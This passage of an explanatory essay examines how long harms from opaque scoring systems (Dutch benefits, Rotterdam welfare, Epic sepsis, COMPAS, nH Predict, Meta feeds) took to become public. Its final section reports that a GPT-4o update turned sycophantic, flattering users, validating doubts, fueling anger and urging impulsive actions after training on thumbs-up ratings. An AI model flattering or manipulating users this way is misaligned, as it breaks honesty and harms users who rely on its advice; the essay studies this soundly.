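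The recognition lag for the nationality indicator was 52 months, from March 2016 to the data protection authority's report in July 2020. Most of that lag was due to organizational opacity. The authority only needed to know that nationality was an input to find that using it was unlawful, and Toeslagen could have supplied a list of inputs at any time. A more readable model would have helped only if people outside Toeslagen could also see it.

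Even full access to the model would have done little to reveal the harm from strict enforcement, because the rule that ruined families was in the law and in how employees applied it. Someone would have had to gather the families' files and count how often a missing document had led to a demand for large sums.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's model was by far the hardest of the four to understand. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used it to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the rules. Each year, it selected the recipients with the highest scores for investigation, 1,000 on average. Some only had to show documents, but inspectors went into others' homes, searched their laundry and counted their toothbrushes. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, analyzes the model in detail.

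The city had built it with the consulting firm Accenture, using a machine learning method called gradient boosting. The model has 500 decision trees. Each tree uses the answers to up to nine questions about a person, such as whether she is a woman or how long she has lived at her address, to assign a number. During training, each new tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. To score someone, the computer adds up the 500 numbers and scales the total to a value between 0 and 1. The model has 315 inputs, including age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance.

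It took the journalists almost two years to get the material. Rotterdam released the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. Instead, it sent charts of how each input was distributed, and the journalists found that the file behind the charts contained the actual records. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most cities are less forthcoming.

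With the model and the data, the journalists could run two tests. One compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. The other measured the effect of a single characteristic. For gender, they made two copies of the data, recorded everyone as a woman in one and as a man in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. Like the city, they counted the top 10 percent of scores as high risk.

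The two tests sometimes gave quite different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest, but the factor fell to 1.09 when the journalists changed only whether someone had a child. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share. The gap in average scores between men and women instead grew, from about 0.01 among real people to almost 0.02 when sex was the only difference. In that second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

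Poor Dutch language skills made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged. When the journalists gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother, the chance of being flagged was more than five times as high as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man. This method can create combinations that rarely exist in reality, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler, so the exact factor is uncertain.

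Age had the largest effect on the model's scores, but the training data provided little basis for scoring young people. People under 27 make up almost 7 percent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have included about 880 of them, but this one included only 52. The model still gave young people higher scores.

The model wasn't very good at finding violations either. By the city's evaluation, it was 50 percent better than picking people at random. Random checks found an irregularity in about 21 percent of cases, which would put the model's hit rate at about 32 percent, so about two out of three people it flagged had probably done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, one of the outside experts, described its performance as "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh given the city's figure.

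#### What the journalists could not explain

The journalists could not determine whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, because Rotterdam did not release the records of who had actually broken the rules. The lack of such records had also limited the analysis of the much simpler French score.

Other gaps came from the model itself. The journalists could calculate any person's score exactly, but the effect of a characteristic such as being a mother varied from person to person, whereas each answer in the French score had a fixed number of points. They also could not test every combination of the 315 inputs, because even with only two values per input, the number of combinations would have 95 digits. They chose combinations that matched people they had interviewed, and they may have missed worse ones.

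One gap involved both model opacity and organizational opacity. The data had numerical codes for 265 languages, but many recipients had the code 0, and the model flagged them disproportionately often. The city admitted that it did not know what the code meant. Reading all 500 of the model's decision trees would not have revealed the meaning, because that information was missing from the city's records.

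#### How much of the delay came from the model?

From the start, Rotterdam's code included a script that could have revealed the bias. It checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. The city confirmed to Braun and colleagues that nobody had used the script, and the internal handbook did not mention it. The script compared only outputs, so it would have worked however complicated the model was.

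External auditors identified problems with the model before the journalists did. In 2021, they found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to an article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. The city paused the model that year. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes date the end of the model to 2023 and credit the journalists, but the tests published that year were of a model that had been out of use for well over a year. Their main argument is more persuasive. They think the city could have identified the bias before it used the model, by looking critically at the categories that went into it.

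The lag was about six years, if the journalists' results in March 2023 count as public recognition. Had Rotterdam released the model and its data in 2017, a similar analysis could have appeared within a year or so, even though the 500 trees would have been no easier to read. If the city had instead used a short list of points but kept it secret, the public would probably have learned nothing sooner. City staff might have noticed that women or people with poor Dutch got extra points, but they could have noticed this by running the script too. These estimates are rough because the city retrained the model every year and the journalists tested only the last version. About 70 percent of its inputs matched those from 2017 and 2018.

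Complexity did more to hinder the repair. The city changed its selection of inputs four times and still could not remove the bias. When many inputs overlap, removing the language test does little if the model still uses the appointments and caseworker comments that correlate with it. A simple model can have this problem too, but people can at least see from its list of points which inputs have replaced the missing one.

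Rotterdam is better evidence than Robodebt because its model really was opaque, and organizational opacity still seems to explain most of the delay. But it is one case, and the bias involved characteristics such as sex and language, which people already knew to check.

### Did officials simply trust the computer?

Another possible explanation for the delays is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other information contradicts it. Officials had evidence against the systems or could easily have got it, but they kept accepting the computer's output. If this explanation is right, more open records would have made little difference, because officials would have ignored those too.

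Michigan is the best evidence for this. The state spent about $50 million on a system and then let it accuse people of fraud without anyone checking the accusations. Many of the findings that employees did handle also seem to have been wrong, as one would expect if they deferred to the computer. In Australia, Human Services restarted Robodebt in 2017 after months of public criticism and kept it running while the tribunal rejected its calculations. Most of the officials and ministers do not seem to have been lying. Of the six people the Royal Commission referred, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found corrupt conduct by only two, and it cleared the minister at the time, Scott Morrison. It also quotes the judge in the first class action, who recalled the saying that "one should usually choose a stuff up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

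But the judge said that in 2021, before the Royal Commission had uncovered much of the concealment. Officials can also be incompetent without trusting a computer. Human Services had used averaging as a last resort for years before it automated the process, so its officials were probably defending a familiar habit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission partly blames the general manager's dishonesty on impossible deadlines and the "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme. Officials who simply believed the computer would have had no reason to mislead the Ombudsman about the legal advice.

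The Dutch evidence is harder to interpret. Employees at Toeslagen made their decisions from documents and a strict reading of the law, so they did not need to trust the model. They may still have been more suspicious of a family because the model had selected it. Testing this would require comparing how they treated those families with how they treated randomly selected families whose papers had the same gaps.

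Once they had evidence, Rotterdam's officials revised the model several times and then dropped it. But they had not run the script that would have given them that evidence years earlier, quite possibly because they trusted the model. If so, automation bias adds to organizational opacity, because people who trust a system do not collect the records that would show it failing. Michigan's unchecked findings fit the same pattern.

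Such trust was easier because of how the systems handled people who did not respond. Robodebt issued debts to people who did not reply, and MiDAS accused people who in many cases had not received proper notice. An official looking at the totals would have seen that tens of thousands of people did not object, and would probably have taken this as confirmation that the system was right.

This explanation does not fit Robodebt after 2016. By then the fault was public and anyone could check the arithmetic, yet the scheme ran for almost three more years. The hidden legal advice explains part of the delay, since without it the Ombudsman published a mistaken report that helped the government defend the scheme. But the government had also counted on about A$1 billion in savings, and the people paying for the error had little power to stop it.

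## Why did outsiders find the faults in hospital, insurance and court scoring tools?

Rotterdam used its model on its own welfare recipients, so the city had everything it needed to find the bias. More often, one organization provides a scoring tool and another deploys it. The provider knows the formula and what the score predicts, while the deployer has the scores and at least some record of what happened to people afterwards. In hospitals and courts, several faults became known only when researchers or journalists matched scores with outcomes. Patients are now suing insurers over tools that allegedly limit care, but the work of matching those tools' outputs with outcomes has barely begun.

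### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. More than half of American hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic had built it from data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

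The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Like the French benefits score, it added up weighted facts about a person, but Epic kept the model proprietary. The penalty kept the weights small, which made the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

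Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They were outsiders to Epic, but they worked at a hospital that used its product, so they had both the scores and the patients' records. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7 percent.

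They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Tossing a coin would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The model got 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

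At the alert threshold that Michigan Medicine used, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic's reply was partly about the choice of threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also caused more false alarms. But the choice of threshold can't explain the area under the curve of 0.63, because that measure takes every possible threshold into account.

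The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms but calls a definition based only on billing codes imprecise. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but not when it began, so it is a poor basis for telling an early warning from a late one.

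The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. When researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, the model did no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024).

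#### Why hospitals had not published such tests

Hundreds of hospitals had the same kinds of records as Michigan Medicine, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. This is probably because Epic had already supplied accuracy figures and checking them takes work. Someone has to decide which patients had sepsis, when it began and which alerts came too late to count. A hospital that gets a bad result also gains little by publishing it. Nurses and doctors would have noticed the false alarms, but when the tool missed a patient, there was no alert for them to question.

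Epic could not have settled the matter from its own data either, because the model's accuracy varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

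#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own patients. It uses gradient-boosted trees, the same method as Rotterdam's welfare model, so it is much harder to interpret than the first version. It also performed better when Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. With thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

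False alarms remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out 10 to 30 percent of the patients with sepsis.

The researchers could test the tree-based model the same way as the simple formula, since the test requires only scores and outcomes. But their study, the first large one at several health systems, appeared more than three years after the release. More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

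#### Applying the counterfactual test

About 30 months passed between the first hospitalizations in the Michigan Medicine study and its publication in June 2021. The hospital had roughly 240 sepsis cases a month. One month of cases would have been enough to estimate that the model missed about 60 to 73 percent of them, so a hospital that tested the model immediately could have published a warning in spring 2019, around two years earlier.

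Publishing the weights would have helped less. A doctor who saw antibiotics on the list might well have become suspicious, but the list could not show how many patients the model missed. Organizational opacity therefore explains most of the delay. The 2021 figures don't show how many patients the delay harmed, because they measure missed alerts rather than deaths, and doctors may have recognized many of the missed cases themselves.

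### A health score that predicted cost

Hospitals and insurers run care-management programs that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated needs. Many use a commercial score to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, not how ill the patient was, and unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses.

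Suppose Anna, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. Anna sees two specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. Denise has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $6,000. If the program accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Anna will get a nurse and Denise won't, even if the score predicts costs perfectly. Denise would qualify only after her health worsened enough to add more than $4,000 to her yearly bills.

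The score affected millions of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Finding a fault like this doesn't require the model's formula, but it does require scores, medical records and costs for the same patients. The scores show whom the program would pick, and the medical records show who was ill. If Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same but are not equally ill, the model is predicting costs as intended, and the fault is that it predicts costs instead of illness. With the model's inputs, investigators can also train a new score to predict illness and see whom it would choose.

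A readable formula would probably not have revealed the fault sooner. Its weights would have looked sensible, since past bills and hospital stays do predict future bills. Someone who knew that the score predicted cost might have guessed the problem, and the vendor could have explained what the score predicted in one sentence without revealing trade secrets. Proving the problem still required health records by race, which the hospitals had. A vendor that checked its score against costs would have found it accurate, and a hospital that looked only at its sickest patients would not have known why the program had passed some of them over.

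### COMPAS

When ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a risk score used by courts, it had to match the scores to criminal records itself. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office provided the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, and matched people to records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases at random and found errors in 3.75 percent.

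They could follow 7,214 people for two years, and they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 percent of the Black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. Among those arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48 percent of the white defendants as low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants.

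#### A dispute that open records could not settle

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the claim of racial bias. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), it relied on a different definition of fairness. One test of fairness is whether a high score means the same thing for Black and white defendants, and on ProPublica's own figures it nearly did. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

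Both sides could be right about the numbers because a larger share of Black defendants in the data had a new arrest (51 percent, against 39 percent of white defendants). For example, a score might work equally well by two standards in two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, it flags 60 percent of the people who are later arrested again, and 60 percent of the people it flags are later arrested again.

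| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 30 | 24 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 20 | 16 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 20 | 16 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 30 | 44 |

In group A, the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who have no new arrest, or 40 percent. In group B, it wrongly flags 16 of 60, or 27 percent. Making those two rates equal would make one of the other measures unequal, unless the score made no mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found that a rule based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. People would still disagree about whether to use that rule, even though anyone could read it.

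#### What secrecy did hide

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which include education and employment, but withheld the calculations as proprietary. According to the company's documentation, the questionnaire's 137 items feed into a few subscales, such as substance abuse. The formula multiplies each subscale, the person's current age and their age at first arrest by fixed weights and adds the results.

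Rudin and colleagues checked this description against public data. If the documented formula were right, the lowest score at each age would fall in a straight line as age increased. Instead, the lowest general score fell by 0.056 points a year up to age 33, by 0.032 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. The documentation may therefore be wrong, but the researchers did not have the answers to questions about work, education or drug use and could not confirm their reconstruction.

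ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues object that this analysis assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age bands, but much of the objection still holds because the model treats a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. With the scoring formula, both sides could have checked whether race affected the scores once the other inputs were the same.

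Secrecy also hides mistakes about individuals. Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal histories and low scores, and could not tell whether someone had mistyped an answer or the formula had worked as intended. A defendant with a wrongly high score cannot tell which happened either. Finding an error in one person's score takes both the formula and that person's answers, because statistics on thousands of people cannot reveal it.

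ProPublica's own work was easier to check because ProPublica published its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in the two-year files, which many researchers had used by then.

Finding the unequal error rates in COMPAS required the sheriff's scores and the clerk's criminal records, but not Northpointe's formula. Researchers at Florida State University had matched scores with criminal records in the same county for a validation study in 2010, so someone could probably have compared the errors by race about six years before ProPublica did. Publishing the formula without matching the records would have shown the public how COMPAS weighs age and employment, but not how often it was wrong. Lack of access to the data delayed recognition of the problem, and the secrecy of the formula then delayed the explanation.

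### nH Predict and other insurance tools

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for older Americans that replaces the government's Medicare program. Some limit how long they pay for a nursing facility after a hospital stay. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, has a tool called nH Predict that estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

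#### What the lawsuits allege

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, joined other patients and families in suing UnitedHealth in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, summarizes the complaint. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. The article adds that internal naviHealth documents set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length.

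naviHealth told Ross and Herman, who investigated it for the health news site STAT, that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need.

The 90 percent error rate that news reports often mention comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to nearly 100 percent.

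Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit. Cigna faces one over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let Cigna doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. In October 2026, the plaintiffs in the Cigna case asked a court to approve a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

#### What investigators have found

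The best official figures cover naviHealth's decisions as a contractor, not its tool. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14 percent of the requests it handled, while insurers that handled their own denied 11 percent. Across all the insurers, patients appealed 18 percent of denials and won 95 percent of those appeals. They won 97 percent of appeals against naviHealth's denials. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 percent of all the denials were wrong, a much more useful minimum than the one from the lawsuit.

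These figures cover admissions that insurers refused to cover, whereas the Lokken family complains about a stay that UnitedHealth cut short. They also cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the people using it. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 73 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 percent for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. According to a company declaration that the court accepted, naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Something other than the tool must explain those denials, and it may also explain some of the nursing-facility denials.

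#### What discovery has produced

In February 2025, a federal judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth had broken its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over much of the evidence. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, what savings the company expected and how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool. The company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code. The order does not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage.

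UnitedHealth had until April 29 to deliver tens of thousands of documents (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*). They go to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the public may not see most of them unless there is a trial. In September, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing their experts to October 14 (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). No court has yet found that the tool caused a wrongful denial.

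The counterfactual test therefore can't produce a date here. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, and more than seven years later the alleged harm still lacks public recognition in the strict sense, because outsiders can't check whether the tool led to the denials. The source code would help only partly, because it would show how the tool arrives at 17 days for a patient, but not whether anyone stopped paying on day 17 because of it.

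To test whether the tool is only a guide, someone would have to compare three dates for each patient: the end date the tool predicted, the date the patient's doctor recommended and the date coverage stopped. If coverage nearly always stopped on the predicted date, even when the doctor had recommended several more weeks, it would be hard to believe that the tool is only a guide. The plaintiffs' case would be much weaker if coverage usually followed the doctor's date.

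UnitedHealth owns both the tool's provider and its deployer, so it could probably make this comparison without asking anyone else for data. Nursing homes and families know what happened to patients after the payments stopped, but each knows about only a few.

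## Who knew first about harms from social media feeds and chatbots?

Meta and OpenAI, like UnitedHealth, both build and run their systems. They can see what hundreds of millions of people read or write, and they can change a system for some users and compare those users with the rest, while everyone else sees little more than their own screen. Staff at both companies often had evidence of harm before the public did, though it is harder to say how much it proved.

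### What Meta's own research found

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal began publishing the *Facebook Files*, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), had copied before she left. Some of the documents described research on Instagram and teenagers, including a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Among teenagers who had thought about suicide, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced those thoughts to Instagram.

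Meta replied, fairly, that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image problems. It added that for the other 11 problems in the survey, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. But all these answers, whether favorable to Instagram or not, are teenagers' opinions about why they felt as they did, and people are often wrong about that.

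The documents also covered a change that Facebook made to its news feed in January 2018 to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Staff gave each kind of response a number of points. A like was worth 1 point, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Other models predicted how likely a user was to respond to each post, and the feed favored posts with a high expected total. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of commenting on it. For an angry political post, the chances are 5 and 4 percent:

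holiday photo = 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.5

political post = 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 30 = 1.25

The political post ranks higher although far fewer people like it. In the fall of 2018, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed warned Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading best on the platform. In 2019, Facebook staff reported internally that political parties in Europe had begun to post more attacks because of the change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied in October 2021 that it made no sense to accuse the company of promoting anger for profit, since advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts. He also said that the company had expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. His account may well be true, but it concerns the company's motives rather than the effects its staff had reported.

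A later study, conducted in 2020 by Meta's researchers and the survey firm Nielsen, came closer to testing cause and effect by examining what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. The study, called Project Mercury, became public in November 2025 through unredacted filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. People who stopped using Facebook "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Meta ended the project without publishing the result. TechSpot reports that the company blamed the result on negative press about social media, while at least one researcher argued internally that the link to social comparison was causal. The filings allege that Meta told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

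Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the study's method was flawed. In a longer reply that Legal Reader quotes, he called it a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome expectation effects, and said that it had failed. Participants in such a study know that they have quit Facebook, so someone who has read that it makes people miserable may report feeling better after a week without it, regardless of its actual effect. This is a serious weakness, but Meta could have published the result and explained the weakness, as researchers routinely do. The finding also concerned users in general, so it would not have shown how Instagram affects 14-year-old girls.

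### What the trials added

Several cases about young users reached trial in 2026. In the states' case against Meta, former employee Arturo Béjar testified that the company's internal studies showed much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than its public statements did. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the states accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of promoting the "Take a Break" feature even though few teenagers used it. Such internal counts are hard to obtain without a trial, because outsiders can see that a safety feature exists but not how many people turn it on.

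Meta denied the allegations and settled on August 26, in the second week of the trial. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, to limit minors to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and to give an independent auditor broad access to its information. Morris reports in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* that Florida rejected the settlement as too small.

In a separate suit brought by New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta in March to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe its platforms were for young people. In August, a judge ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million, as Hay, Knauth and Jones (2026) report in *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*. He ordered safety measures too, but refused to require changes to the algorithm or to features such as infinite scroll. He cited the First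 Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in the first case by an individual to reach a verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). The second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, did not get past jury selection. Meta settled with the second teenager on October 30, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and TikTok and YouTube had settled earlier. Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday (Law360). Morris, citing Bloomberg, reports about 9,800 pending injury cases, and the school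 districts' federal case continues.

The verdicts are weaker scientific evidence than the sums involved suggest. The New Mexico jury could find that Meta had misled people about safety without deciding how much teenage depression Instagram causes. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether negligence had more likely than not harmed one person. Settlements leave both questions undecided and keep witnesses from testifying in public.

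### Does social media make teenagers ill?

Depression and self-harm have risen sharply among American teenagers since about 2012, especially among girls. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are the main cause. The timing fits, and the heaviest users tend to report the worst mental health. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book in Nature, objected that researchers who had looked for large effects had mostly found small ones or none. She added that poor mental health may lead young people to use social media more, rather than the reverse.

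Much of the argument is about the size of the effect. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt's side objects that this average covers all screen use and all teenagers. A small average could also hide serious harm to a minority. If Instagram made 2 percent of girls seriously depressed and had no effect on the rest, the average would barely change, but in a country with 10 million teenage girls, 200,000 of them would be ill.

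Experiments can establish the direction of causation, which surveys cannot. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) had Meta's cooperation, which few outsiders get. About 35,000 adult users gave up Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election, some for six weeks and others for only the first week. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. These effects are small, and participants knew they had quit, which may have affected their answers.

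Even this study did not settle the argument about teenagers, because it could not show what years of use do to someone who starts at 11. It also measured only what happens when one person quits while her friends stay. A girl who quits Instagram alone may lose touch with her classmates and feel worse, yet the whole class might be happier if everyone quit. Testing that would mean randomly assigning entire schools or towns to quit and following them for years. In 2023, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. A court, a parent or a legislator may reasonably act before scientists agree, but the scientific disagreement does not depend on anyone hiding evidence.

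#### Applying the test to Meta

The result of the counterfactual test depends on the claim. The public could have learned in 2019 that many girls blamed Instagram for making their body image worse, about two years before the *Facebook Files*, and could have learned of Project Mercury in 2020, five years before the filings. Organizational opacity explains both delays, because a company can publish a survey or the results of an experiment without understanding its ranking model.

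Model opacity probably played a part in the 2018 feed change. Staff understood the points because they had chosen them, but they could not read the models that predicted comments, so nobody could work out from the points alone which posts would rise. Staff had to wait and compare what spread before and after the change. That took perhaps a year, and the company then kept the findings to itself for more than two years.

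The test gives no date for the claim that social media causes mental illness in many teenagers, because scientists have not agreed that it does. If Meta had published Mercury and let outsiders run larger versions with teenagers, researchers could have had better experiments to argue about by 2021 or 2022, though they would still have disagreed. The EU's Digital Services Act now lets approved researchers request platform data, which may help with future disputes of this kind.

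### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it praised users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had trained the update with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

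An invented example shows how that can go wrong. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 points from the original signals and 5 from the thumbs signal, because some users dislike criticism. A flattering answer gets 6 and 9. With the original signals alone, honesty wins by 8 to 6. If the thumbs signal makes up 40 percent of the total, flattery wins:

honest answer = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

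flattering answer = 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2

With these numbers, flattery scores higher whenever the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total. OpenAI believes something similar happened with its update, which also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

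The tests before release looked good too. The model did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model.

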